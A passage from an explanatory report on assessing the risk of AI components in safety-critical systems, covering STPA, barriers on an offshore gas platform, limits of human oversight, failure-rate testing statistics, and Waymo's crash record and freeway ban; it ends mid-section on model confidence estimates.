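The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example of such an accident. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and sensors on its legs signalled touchdown so that the software could switch the engines off. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the software switched the engines off 40 metres above the surface.

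Aircraft batteries are another example. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A ventilation system should have removed the smoke, but the malfunction also cut the power to its valves. As with the platform's shared detectors, the same problem caused the danger and disabled the protection against it.

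Leveson and Thomas think traditional methods miss such cases because analysts study the parts separately and then combine the results. This works if a part behaves the same way alone as it does in the system, and if there are no feedback loops. The gas model may meet neither condition. If it works well for a year, the operator may stop looking at the raw detector readings.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call these accidents system failures and give Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon as examples. They think analysts often draw the system's boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its immediate users. But they also consider current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of ordinary component failures. So the company still needs to know the gas model's miss rate, even though it measures only part of the risk.

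### Finding unsafe control with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding such accidents before they happen. Its developers treat safety as a control problem, in which people and machines have to keep a system within safe limits.

Analysts first choose the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and identify the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment, which is a narrower meaning than most safety engineers give the word. Gas flowing into the process area is a hazard in this sense, but gas under pressure is not, because the platform cannot operate without it. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as that if gas escapes, someone or something must detect it and stop the flow before the gas ignites.

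Next, the analysts draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a representation of the state of the process, which STPA calls a process model, and a way of choosing actions based on it. The platform's operator is a controller who can close the isolation valves and gets feedback from the detectors and the gas model. The automatic shutdown is a second controller of the same valves. Managers control the operator through procedures, staffing and production targets.

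In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe and hold that there are no others. For the operator's command to isolate the equipment, the four could be as follows.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not isolate the equipment while gas is leaking |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The operator isolates the wrong section, and gas keeps flowing from another |
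| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator isolates the equipment after the gas has reached a source of ignition |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator reopens the valves before anyone has repaired the leak |

The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action or why a safe one might have no effect. Suppose gas leaks in still air and reaches only one detector. The model warns the operator, but the procedure requires confirmation from a second detector before stopping production, so the operator waits. The shutdown doesn't act either, because its specification requires two detectors to pass the limit. The gas keeps leaking even though the model, the operator and the shutdown all did what they were supposed to.

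Other scenarios begin with a mistaken belief. For example, if the model gives no warning of a leak during a storm, the operator might conclude that there is no gas. Accurate feedback does not always correct such a belief. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 1989 Kegworth air crash in England, in which the left engine of a Boeing 737 failed and smoke filled the cabin. On the older 737s that the pilots knew, smoke would have indicated a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down. Several instruments correctly showed that the left engine was faulty, but the pilots held to their first explanation, and 47 people died.

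An analyst could add still air to a fault tree as a shared cause of both failures, but only after thinking of it. STPA is useful mainly because its categories prompt analysts to think of such causes. According to Leveson and Thomas, many comparisons have shown that it finds all the scenarios that older methods find and many more, at lower cost. They promote the method, and researchers presented some of these comparisons at workshops devoted to it, so this is weaker evidence than independent trials would be. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a separate application of STPA to two machine-learning systems, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for recognising faces in criminal cases. In both, the analysts found hazards that nobody had recognised before.

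The four types don't guarantee a complete list of scenarios, because identifying scenarios still depends on the analysts' knowledge and imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for this step, partly because new analysts may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

STPA also doesn't show which scenarios are likely. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method in which analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists. They also hold that software and people do not fail randomly in the way a failure probability requires. This approach keeps the company from using an optimistic number to dismiss the still-air scenario. But if the analysis produces 200 scenarios and the company can deal with only 20 this year, it needs to judge how likely they are and how well founded that judgement is.

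### Where an AI component enters the barriers

Ringstad and colleagues start from the barriers that an oil company already manages and distinguish three roles an AI component can have in relation to them.

| Role of the AI component | Example from Ringstad and colleagues | Possible use on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| It is a technical barrier element itself | It shuts down equipment during an accident | The gas model closes the valves without waiting for the operator |
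| It affects how well technical barrier elements work | It monitors their condition and detects unusual patterns | A model identifies detectors that are probably blocked |
| It affects how well people perform safety-critical tasks | It diagnoses the state of the plant when alarms flood the control room | The gas model warns the operator, as it does now |

A model's role can change without any change to its code. If the company connected the gas model's output to the valves, a missed leak would have the same cause as before, but a false warning would stop production before anyone could question it.

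Ringstad and colleagues give a single list of pitfalls for barrier systems as a whole. The technical ones include wrong predictions, distribution shift, training data with few abnormal events, and a poor choice of model or of the reward used to train it. An assessor who tests the model in isolation may find many of these.

Other pitfalls appear only when people use the model. Operators may rely on it too much, or distrust and ignore it. They may lose the ability to step in because they no longer take part in the main task. The company also has to decide whether to assess the model alone, the operator alone or the two together. An operator with the gas model might respond to more leaks than an operator without it, but to fewer than the model detects.

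The organisational pitfalls include unclear responsibilities, missing backup arrangements, poor training, loss of skills and accountability, and too little money to maintain the model. The model's objectives may also diverge from the company's. For example, if the company rewards its supplier for reducing false warnings, the supplier might make the model less sensitive to small leaks.

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) describes related problems outside the oil industry. Macrae built a framework by analysing 48 public reports on a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona involving an Uber self-driving car. One problem is "learning lag", in which an organisation expands its activities faster than it can learn from the surprises they produce. Another is "performative production", in which people concentrate on narrow public measures of success that do not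 reflect safety. Macrae then used the framework to analyse 40 interviews with 35 people who developed, used or regulated AI in English healthcare. Interviews are useful for identifying what can go wrong, but they are not a good way to estimate how often it happens.

The framework from Ringstad and colleagues is attractive because a company can apply it with its existing barrier diagrams and procedures, and because it makes the assessment specific to one installation. But they describe only the building blocks, and say that practical tools and methods still need work. An assessor who identified "over-reliance" as a pitfall on the platform would have to find a way to measure it elsewhere.

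### Detection that does not depend on the failed software

*"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, written for Havtil by Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues at DNV (2024), examines how AI fits into the industry's barriers. It focuses mainly on detection, because a barrier can only help if someone or something notices that it is needed. Software that has caused an unsafe state can't be relied on to reveal it, and a model facing a situation outside its training may raise no alarm. Even a manual override is not an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the model.

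An automatic safety function with its own sensors solves this problem when a few measurements, such as pressure or temperature, are enough to define the safe state. It acts when a measurement passes its limit, whatever the AI component has done. The platform's shutdown only partly fits this description because its detectors are shared.

Some unsafe states can't be detected with such a simple measurement, so a person has to recognise them from all the available information. Shutting everything down may not be safe either. For example, an offshore drilling rig may depend on a system that constantly adjusts its thrusters to hold it in position, so the crew needs a second way to control the rig if that system fails.

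Markussen and colleagues expect AI to enter the petroleum industry's control functions before its safety functions because the requirements for developing and checking control software are fairly loose. The industry assumes that this software will sometimes fail and relies on independent barriers to prevent an accident when it does. Safety functions, by contrast, must meet strict standards such as IEC 61508. Shutdown logic is also simple, so there is little reason to complicate it with AI.

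This order of introduction is sensible only if the barriers remain independent. As companies automate more, some control functions may become so important that they have to work all the time, as they do in aircraft and trains. Suppliers in those industries develop such functions to a much higher standard, so a petroleum company could end up with a similarly critical function built to looser requirements. Markussen and colleagues therefore say that introducing AI into a control or advisory function may require the company to replace a manually activated barrier with an automatic one.

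They also report that standards recommend counting on a person-activated barrier to reduce risk by a factor of ten at most. The platform's event tree already gives the warning route this much credit, because it assumes that the model misses 1 leak in 10 and that the operator never fails. If the operator also fails to act on 1 warning in 10, the route fails in

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

or 19 percent of leaks. With the original assumption of independent failures, the accident frequency rises from 0.0001 to 0.00019 a year. Even a perfect model would only bring it back to 0.0001. Once the model is fairly good, the company may gain more by improving the operator's working conditions or by making the response automatic.

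### Fuelling a ship with liquid hydrogen

*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes including people and organisation in the risk equation itself. Its example is bunkering, or fuelling a ship, with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether the concentration of escaped hydrogen will, 200 seconds later, exceed the lower flammability limit, the lowest concentration at which it can burn in air. If the system warns the control room, operators can activate barriers and avoid an emergency shutdown, which starts automatically if the hydrogen exceeds the limit.

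Flehmig and colleagues compare a naive design, which adds the AI system with only a voting mechanism as a special safeguard, with a safeguarded design, which also has a component that monitors the AI system and another that checks its input data during operation. In an ordinary event tree, the two extra components look like a clear improvement. The AI system misses fewer dangerous releases, so there are fewer shutdowns and accidents, and more ships finish fuelling.

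Flehmig and colleagues doubt this conclusion because the additional safeguards could increase the risk. Without a good explanation of the monitoring, operators may not understand its messages. Their task also becomes more complex and demands more skill. The outputs of the AI system and the monitor may conflict with each other or with an experienced operator's judgement, and the organisation then needs new procedures and training to decide which to follow.

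To represent this, they place a factor for socio-technical alignment, STA, in front of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, n

Here *f* is the likelihood and *c* the consequences. STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means that the AI system, the operators and the organisation work well together, which reduces the risk. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, and a value above 1 increases it. Assessors would estimate STA from the transparency of the technology, the competence and trust of the operators, and the organisation's safety culture and training. All three must be good for the value to fall below 1.

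The scale is hard to justify. Flehmig and colleagues give no reason for the upper limit of 2. Under that limit, the worst organisation could only double the risk, while an excellent one could reduce it to almost nothing. On the platform, however, an operator who ignored every warning would increase the accident frequency tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001 a year. The meaning of the neutral value of 1 is also unclear, because it depends on what the rest of the calculation already assumes about the operator.

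The multiplication sign stands for an interaction, but its effect on each triplet is not defined. Ordinary multiplication would give strange results. The platform has 0.1 leaks a year, and the likelihoods of the paths through its event tree add up to that number. Multiplying every likelihood by an STA of 2 would raise the total to 0.2, although a badly trained operator doesn't cause more leaks to start. Poor training should instead make the successful paths less likely and the harmful ones more likely.

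The factor can also lead an assessor to count the same problem twice. If poor training leads the operator to ignore 1 warning in 5, the event tree gives 0.00028 accidents a year. An assessor who then chose an STA of 1.8 because of the same poor training would get 0.000504, just above the company's limit of 0.0005. Flehmig and colleagues say that alignment affects the probabilities of events in the tree, so an assessor would need a rule for counting each effect in either the tree or the factor, but not both.

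An ordinary event tree can show that a safeguard increases risk if the assessor changes the right probabilities. Suppose a monitor reduces the gas model's misses from 1 leak in 10 to 1 in 20, but its extra messages increase the share of warnings the operator ignores from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. The warning route would then fail in 24 percent of leaks, up from 14.5 percent.

Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can include these influences as hidden variables, but argue that assessors may then neglect them. The platform's event tree supports this point, since it at first left out operator errors. Flehmig and colleagues present STA as a deliberately simple first idea. They leave open how to weight its three parts and acknowledge that their case study, which has no numerical results, is not a formal validation. For now, the three parts would be more useful as questions to ask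 about each branch of an event tree than as a number that multiplies the result.

### "A human will catch it"

Companies often justify an AI component by saying that it only advises and a person decides. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) divides such oversight into monitoring the system and intervening when something is wrong. For the gas model, relying on this oversight assumes that the operator will act on a correct warning and will also notice a leak when the model gives no warning. Noticing the leak is much harder because nothing draws attention to it.

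Researchers have known for decades that people are poor at monitoring automated systems for unexpected events. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the "ironies of automation" argument from 1983, which holds that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while they lose the skills they need for it. According to research reviewed in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people also detect signals less well as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, and they check a reliable system less often.

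The rarity of leaks on the platform is a serious problem. With 0.1 leaks a year, of which the model detects nine in ten, the operator would see a correct warning about once in 11 years. If the model also gave one false warning a month, fewer than 1 warning in 100 would be real, and an operator who learned from experience would ignore the warnings.

Wrong advice can also make people perform worse than they would with no advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes a 1999 study in which people carrying out flight tasks cross-checked less when automation was present and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves.

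More recent evidence suggests that telling people to check is not enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A company therefore can't judge oversight by how active or confident its operators are.

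Models with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. The paper also cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

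There is also evidence that decision support helps operators, some of it from a setting closer to the platform. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 people in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. AI support reduced the workload people felt and improved their awareness of the situation. They also describe an earlier experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system for nuclear plant operators reduced errors by 25 percent. These results are good reasons to expect that an operator would handle a known leak better with such support, but noticing that the advice is wrong or missing is a different skill.

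Markussen and colleagues conclude that operators may not be able to act as an independent barrier, because they become less likely to take control in a critical situation as a system becomes more capable and reliable. Designers can help by keeping operators involved in decisions, showing them when the system is uncertain and training them in the process. Markussen and colleagues think a deep understanding of the process usually helps operators spot an unsafe state more than an understanding of the AI does.

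Many studies agree that people often miss rare failures of reliable automation, so this general knowledge is fairly strong by Flage and Aven's criteria. The specific knowledge is weak, because the studies involved programmers' tools, medical images and simulators, and none of them shows how often this crew would notice a leak that the gas model had missed. An assessor who relies on the operator to catch such leaks needs evidence from the platform.

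The company could collect data on how well people notice leaks without the model's warnings by releasing small amounts of gas unannounced, with the warnings switched off and the shutdown still active. The results would probably be too favourable, because monthly drills would make leaks 120 times as common as they really are, and people are better at noticing things they have seen recently.

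## Whether testing can establish how often an AI component fails

A monthly drill would give the company only 12 results a year about its operators. The company can test an AI component far more often, using recorded data or staged events, and with enough results it could estimate how often the component fails without relying on opinion. Statisticians can calculate how many results are enough, but the calculation assumes conditions that are hard to meet for a learned model in changing surroundings.

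### Counting tests without a failure

A few experts guessed that the smoke detector, the AI component that looks for smoke in camera images, fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Suppose the company wants to check this with staged fires. If the detector fails with probability *p* on each demand and the demands are independent, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can choose *n* so that a detector with this failure probability would have only a 5 percent chance of passing every test:

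(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. A single failure during the tests considerably raises the number of tests needed.

| Failure probability on demand | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
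| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The company could support a figure of 0.001 in about ten months by staging ten fires a day. If it waited for real fires, and these were as rare as leaks, it would need about 30,000 years. For aircraft failures with a limit of one in a billion flight hours, the same formula requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini write in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that civil aviation therefore lets manufacturers of complex designs support such claims with the thoroughness of their design and checking instead of statistics.

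A component will pass reliably only if its failure rate is well below the limit. A smoke detector that fails on 1 demand in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least one of the 2,995 tests. The gas model has already missed 4 of 40 releases. To show that it misses at most 1 leak in 10, the crew would need no more than four misses in 89 releases, so the model would have to detect all of the next 49. A model with a true miss rate of 1 in 10 has less than a 1 percent chance of detecting all 49.

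The 95 percent confidence describes the test, not the component. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that it means the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent if the failure rate were above the limit. Suppose a supplier made 100 smoke detectors that all failed slightly more often than 1 time in 1,000. About five would pass the test, and the company would wrongly conclude that those five met the limit.

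### Tests that repeat each other

Ten staged fires on the same day, with the same camera, light and type of smoke, may provide little more information than one. If each day's ten tests always give the same result, 3,000 tests run at ten a day provide only as much evidence as 300 independent tests, and they support a failure probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence between test results by assigning a separate probability to a failure that directly follows another failure.

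In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine a monitor that can overrule a driverless car's planned movement. The monitor judges nearly the same scene many times in a row, so they consider independence between its judgements an approximation at best.

They also describe how hard it is to decide what counts as a failure. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car and other road users would have done if the monitor had not intervened, and the answer depends on their simulation. A similar problem can arise on the platform when the gas model gives a warning, the operator isolates the equipment and technicians find no gas. The warning may have been false, or the wind may have carried the gas away before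 they arrived.

### Situations outside the tests

The formula also assumes that testers draw the demands as they occur in use. Suppose the crew stages all its fires in clear weather, and the company concludes that the smoke detector fails on 1 demand in 1,000. In use, 1 percent of demands come in fog, and the detector fails on 30 percent of those. Its overall failure probability is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 0.004

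which is four times the tested figure. Even if the detector never failed in clear weather, fog alone would give it a failure probability of 0.003. If the crew had drawn 2,995 fires from the conditions of actual use, about 30 would have been in fog and the detector would have missed about nine of them.

A company that knows about the fog can test the detector in it directly. If it stages 299 fires in fog and the detector finds them all, the failure probability in fog is at most 0.01, with 95 percent confidence. Fog then adds at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the overall failure probability. A few hundred tests in the right conditions are therefore more useful than thousands in ordinary ones. Engineers use related methods in simulators to expose driverless cars to rare dangers more often, though Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need detailed data, a complete starting distribution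 or a validated simulation.

Someone still has to think of fog and estimate how common it is. Rueß and Burton warn that conditions the designers never considered can also arise over time. For example, a new heater near a camera could produce steam every morning. If the model's uncertainty estimates were good enough, it could at least alert an operator to unfamiliar images.

### Rare events in training and in tests

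Developers usually train a model to reduce its average error over the training examples. Suppose 1 example in 10,000 shows burning oil behind a cloud of steam. A model that gets every one of these wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to correct the mistake. If such fires are equally rare in the tests, there is a 74 percent chance that 2,995 tests will include none. Because the same cases are rare in both training and testing, a model can do well on its tests and still have a serious weakness.

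DNV's *AI + Safety* (2018) argues that models based only on data are unsuitable for decisions about rare, severe accidents. It gives the example of a golf ball hit on the moon. Records of drives on Earth don't show how far the ball would travel, but someone who knows the equations of flight can calculate the distance by changing the gravity and air density.

Engineers on the platform could similarly simulate gas leaks in a storm and use the results to train and test the gas model. DNV also recommends penalising errors during training according to their consequences, so that a missed large leak would count for much more than a false warning. Both measures would probably help, but a test with simulated leaks only shows how the model performs in the simulator. If the simulator is wrong about turbulence behind a large tank, thousands of successful tests will contain the same error.

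### Evidence from an older version

A run of 2,995 failure-free tests is evidence only about the version tested, because retraining can change any of a model's responses. If the supplier updates the smoke detector every month and the crew can stage 500 fires between updates, the tests of any one version can support a claimed failure probability no lower than about 0.006. Even after ten years at that rate, no version would have had enough tests to support 0.001.

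Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose the supplier submits 20 versions in turn, each of which fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the crew tests each with 2,995 new fires. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The company therefore needs to know how many versions failed the test before one passed.

Discarding all the old evidence would also be wasteful, because a small update usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. Salako and Muhammad describe research that applies evidence from the old version to the new one by assuming that the change was an improvement. The result is only as reliable as that assumption, which engineers would need new tests to confirm.

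### Starting from a partial belief

A Bayesian assessor can take prior evidence into account, and so may need fewer tests if the supplier's methods and earlier products inspire confidence. But Bayes' theorem requires a complete prior distribution, and few assessors can justify one.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent confident that this detector fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000". Many prior distributions are consistent with that statement. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the method selects the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Whichever of those distributions is right, the assessor's true confidence can't be lower than the method's result.

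Let *a* be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most a target *t*, and let *b* be the larger limit the company must meet. After *n* tests without a failure, the lowest confidence that the failure probability is at most *b* is

a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This formula comes from the worst case that the prior belief allows. In that case, a good detector only just meets the target, and a bad one has a failure probability just above the limit, where it is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable detector.

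With 90 percent prior confidence in a target of 0.0001, the company needs 830 failure-free tests to be 95 percent confident in a limit of 0.001, far fewer than 2,995. With 50 percent prior confidence, it needs 3,270. The reduction of more than 2,000 tests depends on whether the assessor was right to say 90 percent, which none of the tests can show.

Researchers developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection software, where they expected no failures during testing. AI components do fail, and later versions of the method allow for this. A single failure can greatly reduce the justified confidence. Suppose the assessor also believes that no smoke detector of this kind can fail less often than once in a million demands. If the detector passes 830 tests and fails the next, the lowest justified confidence falls from 95 percent to about 2 percent. A very good detector would hardly ever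 fail, so under the most sceptical assumptions the failure suggests a bad one. The crew would need nearly 7,000 further tests without a failure to return to 95 percent.

Salako and Muhammad found that such results depend on how much detail the records contain. A log might list an error but not whether the monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Treating the two types of error alike can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. In one of their cases, an assessor knew the type of error but had set a minimum only for all errors together. One failure then reduced the lowest justified confidence to zero, and no number of later successes could restore it. An assessor can avoid this by finding evidence for a separate minimum for each type of error.

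### The chance that the assessment is wrong

Sometimes an entire assessment is wrong, because of a false assumption, a missing hazard or a mistake in the argument. Bishop and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. They think a risk figure should include this possibility. If assessors have confidence p_L that the failure probability is at most q_L, and are sure that it is no worse than q_H, then the probability of an accident on the next demand is at most

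p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

Suppose assessors are 99 percent confident that a component fails on at most 1 demand in a million, but accept that it could otherwise fail on 1 in 1,000. The result is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent chance that the claim is wrong. In their own example, Bishop and colleagues combine 99 percent confidence in one failure per billion demands with a worst case of 1 in 1,000, and get about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Further work to reduce the claim from one in a billion to one in ten billion would hardly change the result, while finding an error in the argument could change it a great deal.

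Safe operation makes the worst case less believable, but only slowly. Assessors who start with 80 percent confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 need about 1,000 demands without an accident before the upper bound on the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues therefore support introducing new systems in small numbers and watching for near misses as well as accidents. A component that receives 1,000 demands a day could reach this point in a day, but a gas model that encounters a real leak once in ten years could not.

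Someone who rates the strength of knowledge will ask what evidence supports the 99 percent. If the right figure were 90 percent, the risk in the first example would be about 0.0001 instead of 0.000011, because the risk is almost proportional to the assessors' doubt about their own work. That doubt is also the number with the least evidence behind it. The assessors need evidence for the worst case too, since a component with a serious flaw might fail on far more than 1 demand in 1,000.

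As a partial answer, Bishop and colleagues propose studying how often safety claims have turned out to be wrong, and how badly. This seems feasible in aviation, where regulators publish accident data and order corrections to aircraft already in service. It is much harder for AI in the Norwegian petroleum industry, which still had no reported AI incidents to study in 2025. An assessor there could still use the formula to show the company how much the doubt matters, but should rate the knowledge behind the 99 percent as weak, because no one can estimate that doubt well.

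### Driverless cars as a test case

Cars meet far more demands than platforms do, so driverless taxis offer a better opportunity to learn from use. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

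More ambitious claims require much more driving. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that driverless cars had a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would take about 11 billion, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing the injury rate would take fewer miles because injuries are more common, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars match the reported human rate. These figures are based on a fixed human rate, although the human death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

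When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles, and they considered it impossible to collect enough evidence about deaths before self-driving cars were sold. Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about 3 compared with an expected 58.

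These are strong results for injuries, but they don't establish how death rates compare, because human drivers at the 2013 average would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the results differed widely between cities, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

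| City | IIHS: crashes reportable to police, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo: crashes causing injury, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | More than human drivers | 84% fewer |

San Francisco has the smallest reduction in one column and the largest in the other. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both analyses are good evidence that the cars crash less often overall than human drivers, but a company choosing its next city would learn little from a single average.

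### The freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

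Waymo already knew that its robotaxis could enter highway construction zones. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) lists at least 13 earlier cases, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July, but its cars entered another closure in November.

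None of this contradicts Waymo's 82 percent figure, which compares crashes on surface streets only. For the same reason, the figure can't be used to defend the freeway service, just as tests of a smoke detector in clear weather can't show that it works in fog. The ban is also not evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because people drive into construction zones too, and the reports don't compare how often each does so.

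Even a record that covers every type of road can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a Waymo car meets a rare situation once in a million miles and injures someone in 1 of every 10 encounters. Over 271 million miles, this would add about 27 injury crashes to roughly 180, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82 to 80 percent. The average may well be the most important number for the public as a whole, because it weights each situation on those streets by how often it occurs, but the failure rate in construction zones is more important for someone who works in them.

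Rare situations also differ from each other, so fixing how a system handles one gives little evidence of how it will handle the next. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall as Waymo's sixth. Earlier recalls concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, and obstacles such as chains, gates and utility poles.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, says this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions, because today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. The record is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing cars has produced safe versions so far, but weaker evidence that any particular new version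 is safe. Waymo bases its decision to release a new version on a safety case and tests of that version, not on the crash record.

### Evidence that would answer the question

The answer is already fairly clear for ordinary driving on surface streets, and more miles will mostly refine it. Assessing the freeway service requires its own crash rate and a human crash rate for the same kinds of freeway. Waymo plans to report the two types of road separately once it has enough miles.

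To establish how often its cars fail at construction zones, Waymo would have to count the closures they pass correctly as well as those they enter. Three entries in 100 closures would be alarming, but three in 100,000 might be better than human drivers manage. Waymo could also stage closures on a test track. If the current software handled 299 varied closures without entering one, that would support a failure rate of at most 1 percent for closures of that kind. Someone outside the company should design some of them, because engineers who have just corrected a fault are likely to test the cases they had in mind when they fixed it. California will keep its restrictions until Waymo shows that the cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Such evidence would address the doubts about the cars more directly than another 100 million miles on city streets.

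The platform's owner needs less evidence for the gas model alone, because the automatic shutdown allows the model to miss 1 leak in 10. A few dozen releases in each season could show that the model meets this limit, if it performs well enough. It is harder to establish how often the shutdown fails when the model has missed a leak. To show that this chance is at most 1 in 100, the crew would need to observe 299 missed leaks in which the shutdown worked every time. With a model that misses 1 leak in 10, that would take about 2,990 releases, all large enough to trigger the shutdown, which would be far too dangerous. If the company fits separate detectors for the shutdown, engineers can test it without waiting for the model to fail, and 299 successful trials would be enough. They would still need to know the design well enough to rule out anything else that could disable the model and the shutdown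 at once.

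## Whether a model's own uncertainty estimate says how much is known

Tests cover only the situations that testers thought of, but many AI components produce a confidence figure with every output, whatever the situation. If the gas model gives a leak a probability of 97 percent, the operator has some guidance at that moment. An assessor might be tempted to use such figures instead of rating the knowledge behind the model. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) advise defining the types and sources of uncertainty before quantifying it. The common methods for estimating uncertainty draw on quite different sources.

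### Class probabilities and calibration

A model that sorts inputs into classes usually computes a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual formula for class *k* is

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

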